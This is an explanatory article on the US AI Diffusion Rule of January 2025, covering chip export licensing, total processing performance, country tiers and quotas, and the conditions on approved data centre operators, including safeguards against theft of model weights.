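# The AI Diffusion Rule: US chip quotas by country and export controls on model weights

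## US chip export controls before 2025 and the problem the rule addressed

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the US Commerce Department published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It set quotas on the advanced AI chips that most countries could buy, gave approved data centre operators larger allowances on strict conditions, and for the first time required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the department, by then under Donald Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

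### Licences, lists and chips made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and their legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, the President regulates exports under this act primarily through Commerce.

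An exporter first finds the item's entry on BIS's Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for high-performance AI chips and 4A090 for the computers and circuit boards that contain them. The ECCN, destination, buyer and intended use together determine whether the sale needs a licence, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The same factors apply if the buyer later ships the item to another country or transfers it to someone else in the same country.

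A licence exception lets an exporter make a sale that would otherwise need a licence, without applying for one, if the sale meets certain conditions. When BIS first controlled AI chips, it allowed few exceptions. One let companies replace parts in equipment that had reached its owner lawfully, and another covered shipments to US government agencies.

If no exception covers an export, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application under a policy it has already announced. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. A presumption of denial reverses that default, and case-by-case review has no default. A presumption of denial is formally a licensing policy, not a ban, but the difference is small for a company planning its sales.

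Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips sold by Nvidia, the leading designer, so these controls would have little effect on AI chips if they covered only goods exported from the United States. BIS controls foreign-made chips through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a chip to the EAR if it meets two conditions. First, the chip must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Second, the seller must know that the chip is going to a destination that BIS has specified. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on American tools and software, so nearly every advanced chip meets the first condition, and the extent of US control depends on which destinations BIS specifies.

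BIS wrote a version of the rule aimed at the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In 2022 it wrote one for AI chips bound for China, and in 2023 it added dozens of other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this to destinations anywhere in the world. BIS kept the worldwide reach when it repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

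### Total processing performance and model weights

To control "advanced" chips, BIS needs a number that separates them from ordinary ones. In 2022 it multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, and controlled chips that scored 4,800 or more and also had fast connections to other chips. Companies complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning in the industry. BIS accepted the point, and in 2023 it replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP), for which it laid down how to count:

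TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. The H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second, but each counts twice as much, so the score is roughly the same.

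TPP can also be added across chips, which made it a convenient unit for quotas. Dividing a total by 15,800 converts it to H100 equivalents. The AI Diffusion Rule let most buyers receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House converted to roughly 1,700 chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). A buyer who chose a newer chip with twice the TPP would get half as many. TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, so BIS has had to deal separately with other properties, such as how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

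The AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights as well as chips. BIS defined weights, which a model learns in training, as numerical parameters within the model that help determine its outputs in response to inputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, or retrain it for other purposes, without paying for the original training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model over a network, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Until 2025, no ECCN specifically covered model weights.

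### From China to dozens of countries, 2022 to 2024

During the first Trump administration, BIS mostly targeted individual companies. It added Huawei and other Chinese firms to its Entity List, a register of organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence. The list covers only the firms it names, so a sister company or a newly founded firm can place the same order. The Congressional Research Service also found that BIS never added several important Chinese chip companies.

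On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved from restricting particular companies to restricting a technology for an entire country. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell any chip in ECCN 3A090 to any buyer in China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS also restricted the machinery for making advanced chips. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. BIS justified covering civilian buyers by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between commercial research and the defence industry and so makes it hard for an American seller to tell where a chip will end up.

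Nvidia responded by designing chips for China that fell just under the limits. In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by no longer using the speed of a chip's connections as a test, so slowing the connections no longer exempted a powerful chip (National Law Review, 2023). BIS also added a test for performance density, which is a chip's TPP relative to its physical size. This test covers small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

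The geographic change mattered more for what followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement from China to three of the EAR's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for members that also belong to certain groups of close partners. D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The other two groups reflect older concerns about national security and missile technology, and adding them extended the requirement to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial. The rest faced a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, so an application for a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Dubai was treated like one for China.

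Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand belonged to none of the three groups. An exporter could ship H100s to an ordinary Malaysian buyer without a licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the exporter did not know that the chips were going on to China. The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement to those four countries and the rest of the world, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS imposed a new licence requirement on the four by name, citing the risk of diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item from its approved buyer or place to a forbidden one.

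BIS also knowingly left a second gap open in 2023. Export controls apply to the movement of an item, and no chip moves when a company in Shanghai rents time on chips in a data centre in another country. BIS wrote that it was concerned that Chinese users could undermine the controls this way and that it was still considering how to regulate the practice. In the same document, it responded to industry critics who had warned that the controls would help Chinese suppliers. It acknowledged that the restrictions might create an opportunity for those suppliers and said it would watch for this and adjust.

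Because a licence requirement now covered the Gulf, large cloud companies had to apply for a licence for each shipment there. At the end of September 2024, BIS offered them an alternative, the data centre validated end user (VEU) authorisation. BIS had created the VEU programme in 2007 for trusted buyers in China. It vets a recipient in advance, and suppliers can then ship to that recipient without a licence for each order. The data centre version was the first scheme in which BIS offered foreign operators easier access to AI chips in return for accepting scrutiny. The AI Diffusion Rule built on it three and a half months later.

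On December 2, 2024, BIS issued another round of controls, which restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists this as the first of eight major changes in the package. These controls were still aimed at China, while the rule BIS was preparing at the same time mostly concerned other countries.

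### What worried officials in late 2024

One concern was that chips would be diverted to China. A trading company in a country with no licence requirement could legally buy servers and resell them there, and the American manufacturer might never find out. The Congressional Research Service listed this concern first in its account of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it described as an effort to curtail China's access to advanced chips and computing power through third countries.

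Smuggling aside, developers were planning very large data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia using legally obtained chips, and the 2023 controls were poorly suited to judging these projects. The controls mostly did not apply in Southeast Asia. They did apply in the Gulf, but licensing officers judged each application separately and approved it unless they found something wrong, with no limit on the total computing power in one country. A series of unobjectionable shipments could therefore add up to a cluster large enough to train a frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability). Whoever controlled the site could then rent it to Chinese customers or train such a model outside the reach of US policy.

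A different concern was that American companies' expansion abroad would expose their model weights to theft. If a US developer trained or ran its best closed model in a foreign data centre, the weights would be stored on machines that local staff, the local government or intruders might be able to access. Anyone who stole a copy would have the trained model without needing the chips to train it, and chip controls would not apply to that copy.

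In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on two government assessments from 2024 of the dangers of advanced models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had judged that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence uses, support powerful cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Department of Homeland Security had reached a similar view on such weapons. BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that supplies protocols and helps a novice when an experiment goes wrong. Officials presented these as forecasts of what models might make possible as they improved. The forecasts justified acting early, but they were not a basis for deciding where to set a limit on chips or training.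 BIS also expected the same models to bring large economic and social benefits if vetted organisations used them under secure conditions.

The fact sheet that the White House released with the rule reflected both expectations. Its restrictive aims were to stop smuggling, close other loopholes in the earlier chip controls, raise security standards and keep the weights of advanced closed models from adversaries. It also mentioned keeping frontier training in the United States, an aim that applied to friendly countries as well as to China. The administration also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". It intended foreign hospitals, universities and governments to keep buying American chips, and planned to make most small orders easier.

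Every chip sold abroad extends the reach of American technology but also adds to the computing power outside US territory. Refusing the sale keeps the chip at home but may send the buyer to a competitor. BIS tried to reconcile these aims by allowing exports with conditions attached. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set export and security terms for the world's AI market. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* emphasised how far the rule went beyond the earlier controls on China and a few other countries, since BIS would now decide how many chips a country could import, where operators could install them and how they had to secure them.

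Such terms work only if exports require a licence, because a buyer who can order freely has no reason to accept conditions. BIS therefore extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the entire world, and used exceptions, quotas and advance approvals to vary how strictly it applied to each country.

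## Country groups and chip quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement covered chips in ECCN 3A090.a and computers containing them, including those made abroad. Less powerful chips, in ECCN 3A090.b, stayed under the 2023 rules, and buyers in most countries could still order them freely.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two main reasons for requiring licences worldwide. Public reporting had identified Chinese companies that bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. A worldwide requirement would also show the US government where advanced chips were, who was using them and for what. The government could get this information without refusing licences, and for much of the world's demand BIS either removed the need to apply or promised to approve applications.

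### How BIS would have decided an application

The rule's limits on chip exports to a country depended on which of three groups the country belonged to. Commentators soon called these groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, although those names do not appear in the regulations.

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company from one of these countries could receive chips anywhere in the group without applying for a licence, under a new exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or to users whom the EAR forbids, and not to rent them to outsiders for training models large enough to fall under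 the new control on weights. The seller had to send BIS the certificate only if the buyer was receiving a total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. If a transaction did not fit the exception, the company could apply for a licence with a presumption of approval.

Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the existing presumption of denial for them. It did not relax this presumption until January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China and Macau, such as Nvidia's H200, to case-by-case review.

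Everywhere else was Tier 2. BIS would presume approval for license applications until a country reached its quota, then apply a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial.

BIS considered the place of delivery as well as where the buyer and its ultimate parent company were headquartered.

| Buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent | Delivery in Tier 1 | Delivery in Tier 2 | Delivery in Tier 3 |
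|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | No application, after a certificate | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 2 | Presumption of approval | Presumption of approval up to the quota, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Tier 3 | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

This headquarters test already applied to Tier 3 companies under the 2023 controls. The AI Diffusion Rule moved it to a different section of the EAR, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, exporters were unsure whether the older test still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). BIS later confirmed that the test remained in effect.

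The rule newly applied a similar test among countries that the United States regarded as friendly. An Indian company's subsidiary in Frankfurt could not use the Tier 1 exception and would have had to apply for a licence. Two overlapping provisions covered its application. One presumed approval for anything delivered in a Tier 1 country, and the other subjected companies with Tier 2 parents to country quotas. BIS measured quotas by the country of delivery, and Germany had no quota, so approval seems more likely. A German company sending servers to its own data centre in Poland would also have needed a licence, again with a presumption of approval.

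### The countries that BIS left out of Tier 1

Tier 2 included many US allies, among them the NATO members Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Greece. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1, so licensing rules differed within the EU's single market. Israel, India, Singapore, Switzerland and Yemen were also in Tier 2, each with the same quota.

BIS named two criteria for Tier 1. The government must have taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the country must have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further security interests it shares with the United States. BIS did not publish an assessment of any country against these criteria, so outsiders have had to guess why particular countries were left out.

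CSIS made the fullest attempt to explain the choice of the 18 partners. It sorted them into members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, close Western European allies and countries important to semiconductor production. It also inferred that Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement resembled its own. By this account, BIS saw a risk of diversion in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia, while India's tradition of nonalignment and Switzerland's neutrality counted against them. CSIS noted that Israel was in Tier 2 but did not specifically explain why.

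These explanations are plausible, but none works as a general rule. Ireland is also neutral, and it was in Tier 1. Weak export controls don't easily explain the exclusion of Poland or Portugal, since BIS had already placed both in Country Group A:5, the EAR's list of close partners that qualify for easier treatment on many sensitive goods. India, Switzerland, Greece and the Baltic states were also in A:5. BIS may have held AI chips to a stricter standard than other goods, or the second criterion may have mattered more than CSIS supposed. A small AI industry could explain Portugal's absence from Tier 1, but it could hardly explain Israel's.

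The quota would not have constrained several of these countries for some time. It allowed more than a billion dollars' worth of chips, and few governments or companies in the Baltic states were planning to buy that many. Their complaints, which a later section covers, were partly about being ranked below other countries. The quota mattered sooner for countries whose plans depended on very large data centres. CSIS listed India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026.

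### The size of the quota

Each Tier 2 country could receive 790,000,000 TPP under licence over the three years from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the H100's score gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

CSIS used a slightly more exact score to calculate a total of 49,901 chips, which it priced at roughly $1.25 billion. The count is so close to 50,000 that officials probably started with that number of chips and converted it into TPP.

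CSIS said the quota was more than double the roughly 25,000 A100 chips that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Counting chips understates the difference. An A100 scores about 5,000 TPP, so those chips total about 125 million TPP, and the quota was six times as large.

BIS wrote that the quota would let Tier 2 buyers develop any model short of the frontier. If one project obtained a country's entire quota as H100s and ran them at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, it would complete 10^26 operations in roughly two months. BIS began to control a closed model's weights at that amount of training. A determined country could therefore have reached the threshold within its quota, but it would have had to give every licensed chip to one project, and BIS expected the frontier to move well beyond 10^26 by 2027.

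The quota was the same for every country. India would have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people and Estonia one for about every 27. A uniform figure is simple to administer and saves BIS from ranking dozens of governments, but it does not reflect a country's needs or the risk of chips leaking from it to China.

### What counted towards the quota

The document collection AGORA reproduces the regulatory text as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Under that text, BIS would add up the TPP of the chips "licensed to each destination" from 2025 onwards. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. Neither did the following:

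- chips for data centre operators that BIS had approved in advance, which had separate allowances;
- small orders under the exception described below;
- chips that private companies held only to develop, manufacture or store such products, provided that the finished goods were not going to Tier 3;
- powerful chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, such as high-end graphics cards, which had their own exception.

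BIS described the quota as a limit on the installed base, the chips in place at a given time. Chips would stop counting once they failed or their owner moved or resold them. Yet BIS planned to track the quota through the purchase orders attached to licence applications, and those orders record only what buyers intend to bring in. BIS would have needed another source of information to give a country credit for failed chips.

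Each application had to cover a single country and include a firm purchase order, which could be conditional on approval. The licence would normally last one year. These requirements made it harder for a company to reserve part of a quota with speculative applications. They did not divide the quota among buyers, and the rule gave the host government no role in dividing it, so in practice early applicants would have had the advantage.

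When a Tier 1 company bought chips for a Tier 2 country, whether they counted towards that country's quota depended on how it bought them. For example, a French cloud company's chips for a data centre in Brazil would have counted towards Brazil's quota if it bought them under an ordinary licence, but not if BIS had approved it as a universal validated end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) addresses this almost directly. It states that any TPP BIS approves under a licence for a company without validated status counts against the host country's quota, and there is no exemption for Tier 1 companies.

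The rule left unclear whether the French company could still have received licences once Brazil's quota was full. One provision establishes a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in Tier 1 countries and mentions no limit. Read literally, the quota provision covers any delivery to a Tier 2 country, but in the preamble BIS applied the quota policy only to companies from outside Tier 1. On that reading, Tier 1 companies could have used up Brazil's quota and kept receiving licences while BIS turned down Brazilian companies. BIS stopped enforcing the rule before any country could raise the question.

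Once a country's quota was used up, companies without a Tier 1 parent would have been refused licenses until after 2027, because the quota did not renew each year. Approved operators, small buyers and manufacturers could still have imported chips, so CSIS slightly overstated the limit when it wrote that such a country could import no more.

BIS set up a public dashboard of the TPP it had licensed to each country. It first gave January 1, 2025 as the start of the count, but the February update of its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) changed this to January 13, the day the rule took effect. Until the compliance date in May, sellers still needed licences to sell to the United Arab Emirates but not to most buyers in Malaysia. If BIS had counted only licensed chips, as the regulatory text implies, the Emirates would have begun using up its quota before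 Malaysia did.

### Small orders

License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let a buyer outside Tier 3 with no Tier 3 parent receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. At the training speed assumed above, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to complete 10^26 operations, so a buyer was unlikely to train a frontier model with one year's allowance.

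The limit applied to the ultimate parent company across all its suppliers, so a group could not raise its limit by ordering through several subsidiaries or from several sellers. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, without distributors. Before the first shipment, the buyer certified that it had not reached the limit, and the seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of exporting. The seller also had to notify BIS before any shipment above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to report when it reached the annual maximum.

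BIS did not limit the number of small buyers in a country. Thirty companies each taking the full allowance for one year, or ten doing so for three years, would have brought in slightly more computing power than the country's three-year quota. Chips split among unrelated companies would have been of limited use for one large training run, so the arrangement relied on BIS being able to recognise when several buyers had a common owner, which shell companies would try to hide.

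### Doubling the quota through government assurances

BIS could raise a Tier 2 country's quota by up to 100 per cent, to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), if the country's government assured the United States that it would protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations. A company that wanted more chips than the quota allowed could also prompt negotiations. BIS asked such companies to say so in their licence applications and to name the foreign officials whom the US government should contact.

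The rule did not specify what a government had to promise, or how much it would receive if it promised only part of that. US negotiators could therefore fit the terms to each country, but a government deciding whether to tighten its own export controls could not know what it would get in return.

When BIS published the rule, its list of countries that had given assurances was empty, and BIS does not appear to have added any before it abandoned enforcement four months later. The United Arab Emirates eventually obtained easier access by another route. A July 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going there but exempted the country's government agencies, along with Emirati companies and US AI companies on a separate approved list. Those exemptions depend on the buyer, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the whole country a larger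 quota.

### A fixed quota and faster chips

CSIS calculated how many chips the quota would have covered for two Nvidia products that were about to replace the H100:

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips within the standard quota |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 |

CSIS presented this as a shrinking quota, and extrapolated to about 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027. But by the measure BIS used, 13,200 GB300s can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, and they would use less electricity. A country that waited for newer chips would therefore have lost no computing power in absolute terms.

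The quota would have shrunk relative to the computing power available elsewhere, and BIS's figures can be used to estimate how fast. BIS set allowances for approved national operators at the cluster size it thought necessary to train the most advanced models of about 12 months earlier. The allowance for early 2026 therefore implies a frontier cluster of about 1.9 billion TPP in early 2025, and the allowance for late 2027 implies one of about 5.1 billion in late 2026. The country quota was 42 per cent of the first figure and 16 per cent of the second.

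The quota is even smaller relative to the sites that companies were planning for 2026. CSIS cited a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that at least ten campuses of around a gigawatt each would come online in the United States within two years. If each GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a country's entire quota would draw less than 30 megawatts, or about 3 per cent of the power of one such campus.

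BIS could have made the country quota grow, as it did with the limit for approved national operators, which was scheduled to rise from 633 million TPP per company at the start of 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027. It kept the country quota fixed at least partly to limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to meet the conditions for approval. From the second quarter of 2025, one approved company could have installed more chips in a Tier 2 country than the country's whole quota allowed. If the quota had risen in step with the frontier, companies would have had less reason to accept inspection and security requirements.

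The rule would have hurt buyers that needed more than 1,700 H100s a year but could not meet, or could not afford to meet, those requirements. They would have needed more computing power as models grew, while competing for a fixed amount. BIS planned to review quotas for later years annually with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but it announced no figures beyond 2027. Until then, the only dependable way for a Tier 2 company with large plans to keep expanding was to win approval as a data centre operator.

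## Approved data centre operators: larger allowances and their conditions

A company planning a large data centre in a Tier 2 country could apply to become a validated end user (VEU). If approved, its chips would not count towards the country's quota, and its suppliers would not need a licence for each shipment. In return, the company had to meet security standards, allow inspections and accept limits on what it did with AI.

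The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened validated end user status to data centres and presented it as a way to build "trusted ecosystems" for advanced chips. In that first version, BIS set the conditions separately for each operator, so a company could not know its exact terms until BIS had reviewed it. According to WTTL's trade press account, *Data Center Validated End User Program*, a successful applicant would get a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions, which might include on-site inspections or a ban on access by anyone working for a country of concern.

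The AI Diffusion Rule split the approval for data centre operators into two types and listed the conditions in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Universal approval (UVEU) was for companies from Tier 1 that wanted to build in many countries. National approval (NVEU) covered one company in one country, and any company could seek it unless its headquarters or parent was in Tier 3.

### Applying for universal approval

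In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that a data centre often involves several companies. One may own the building, another guard it, and a third own the servers and rent them out. BIS made the owner of the chips responsible for the application. If a different company operated the chips, that company needed its own universal approval. The owner also had to name any other company whose help it needed to meet the conditions, and supply that company's signed certification.

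In its application, the owner described the company and listed the items it wanted by ECCN. The regulations, as reproduced on the trade website CustomsMobile, required every name under which the owner did business and every address in the countries concerned. The owner also had to describe its dealings with governments and militaries in Tier 3, its plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of its data centres, and its training in export controls. It then certified that it would follow Supplement No. 10, but had until January 15, 2026 to meet the three paragraphs that would take the most work, which covered site security, protection of AI systems and staff vetting.

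BIS reviewed applications with other agencies. It aimed to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application, though it qualified this with "as appropriate". It also promised not to impose conditions on the original approval beyond those in Supplement No. 10. After approving a company, BIS would add it to the public list of validated end users in Supplement No. 7 to Part 748. Until BIS updated the list, the company could show suppliers its approval letter.

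An approved company could receive chips at its own data centres in Tier 1 and Tier 2 countries, but it needed separate permission to pass them on to anyone else. It had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data centre, and 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a country it had not mentioned before. BIS could respond to the 60-day notice by requiring a licence or adding conditions, even though *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House fact sheet released with the rule, described universal status as "global and enduring".

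### Where a universal operator could place its chips

BIS limited how universal operators could distribute their computing power across countries, rather than giving them a fixed number of chips. An operator could place no more than 25 per cent of it outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside Tier 1. A US company also had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States. BIS measured these shares in TPP and counted every advanced chip owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, including chips bought without using the approval.

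For a US cloud company that owned one million H100 equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP, the limits would have worked out as follows:

| Location | Limit | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company could have put 250,000 chips in Tier 2 countries and another 250,000 in partner countries such as Japan and Germany. It would have needed at least four Tier 2 countries to use its full share there, because three could have held only 210,000 between them. A French company of the same size would have faced the 25 and 7 per cent limits but could have kept the other 750,000 in France.

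The value of universal approval depended heavily on how many chips a company owned. In this example the company could place 70,000 H100 equivalents in India, more than India's country quota of 50,000. A company with a tenth as many chips could place only 7,000 there. The White House expected the 7 per cent limit to allow "hundreds of thousands of chips", which implies a company with about three million or more.

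The limits would also have tied expansion abroad to expansion at home. A US company at its 7 per cent limit in India would have had to add about 133,000 H100 equivalents in other countries before installing 10,000 more in India, to keep the Indian share at 7 per cent. At the 25 per cent limit, it would have needed three new chips in Tier 1 for every new chip in Tier 2. This would have kept most of a company's computing power in the United States and partner countries, as the White House intended, but it set no fixed limit on the size of a foreign site. A company with five million H100 equivalents could have placed 350,000 in a single Tier 2 country.

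These limits applied only to holders of universal approval, so a smaller Tier 1 company might have done better without it. Such a company could have applied for ordinary licences, which carried a presumption of approval, or for national approval, which BIS did not restrict to Tier 2 companies.

### National approval and its quarterly limits

An applicant for national approval went through most of the same steps. The owner of the chips applied, certified that it would follow Supplement No. 10, and had the same January 2026 deadline for the supplement's most demanding paragraphs. The owner needed a separate approval for each country. BIS set no target for decision time and could add requirements based on the location's security risks.

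National applicants also had to give BIS a list of their current and potential customers, unless a legal prohibition or similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it. They had to explain how they could verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, since a short delay would show that the chips could not be far away.

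The rule was inconsistent about whether a Tier 2 company needed its government's help. Under one provision, the United States "may" seek assurances from the country where the operator wanted to build. Under Supplement No. 10, a Tier 2 company was eligible only if its own government had an arrangement with the United States. For an Indian company building in Kenya, the first provision concerned Kenya's government and the second concerned India's. If BIS had applied Supplement No. 10, a company that met every technical standard could still have had to wait for a diplomatic agreement.

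Once approved, the operator could build up to a limit that rose over time:

| Period | Limit per company in one country (TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
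| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

As with the country quota, officials probably chose the chip counts first, since the TPP limits convert to round numbers of H100s at 15,825 TPP each. Each figure is the total a company could have installed by then, so a company with 40,000 in the first quarter of 2025 could add 20,000 in the second. The country quota's allowance for failed, relocated or resold chips applied here too.

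These limits were separate from the country quota. If BIS had approved three companies in Kenya, they could together have installed 960,000 H100 equivalents there by 2027, and Kenya's other buyers would still have had the whole quota of 50,000. One company approved in three countries could also have installed 960,000 in total. BIS did not limit how many companies it could approve in a country, so the country's total depended on how many it approved.

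The limits were about a year behind the frontier, but they still allowed enough computing power to train a controlled model, which generally meant a closed-weight model trained with at least 10^26 operations. At the training speed assumed for the country quota, 40,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about ten weeks, and 320,000 in nine days. BIS therefore had to rely on the operator's promise not to train such a model, as well as on the chip limits.

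### Conditions on security

Many of the 19 paragraphs in Supplement No. 10 concerned the theft of chips and weights. An operator's data centres had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's programme for approving cloud services for its own agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security added nine controls from the federal catalogue of security measures that FedRAMP uses. An outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year. The assessor had to be recognised by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level.

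Approved operators could not have windows in their server areas and needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. They also needed hardware and software that could detect tampering, and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. They had to track chips in transit, report any theft or loss within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

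BIS added rules to prevent the theft of model weights. The weights of a controlled model had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data. For every connection through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, the operator had to work out the data rate that legitimate use required and block anything higher. If a connection was fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

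For a model whose weights fill one terabyte, the six-month test sets a threshold of about 63 kilobytes per second. A commercial service serving thousands of users at once could easily exceed that, so it would have needed the restricted interface. An internal connection between servers is normally thousands of times faster, and an intruder who controlled one could copy a terabyte in minutes. The test therefore focused mainly on the connections through which a thief could take the weights fastest.

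Staff could also steal weights or help someone else steal them. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and run a programme to detect insider threats. BIS wanted operators to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service in a Tier 3 country. Read literally, this covered former civil servants from any department. People who had worked for a Tier 3 company could still be given unescorted access, but only after the operator had examined their continuing ties to it.

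It is unclear how much of a company's existing business these rules would have affected. BIS applied them to "the VEU's datacenters" and did not explicitly limit them to sites that received chips under the approval, though it may have meant only those sites. If the rules covered every site, a US cloud company might have had to rebuild domestic data centres to expand in Brazil.

### Conditions on alignment with the United States

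An operator also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in China or other Tier 3 countries. It had to stop depending on anything on the Federal Communications Commission's list of equipment that threatens US security, which includes products from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

This requirement could have been especially hard to meet for telecommunications companies, many of which had built their networks with Huawei equipment. BIS did not make clear whether it applied only to data centres. The paragraph begins by placing a duty on the operator and all its parents and subsidiaries, which suggests that a company's mobile network could disqualify its data centre business. Yet the application form required only a plan to "limit" Chinese equipment in the data centre and its supply chain, a lower standard that a company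 could meet without replacing its mobile masts.

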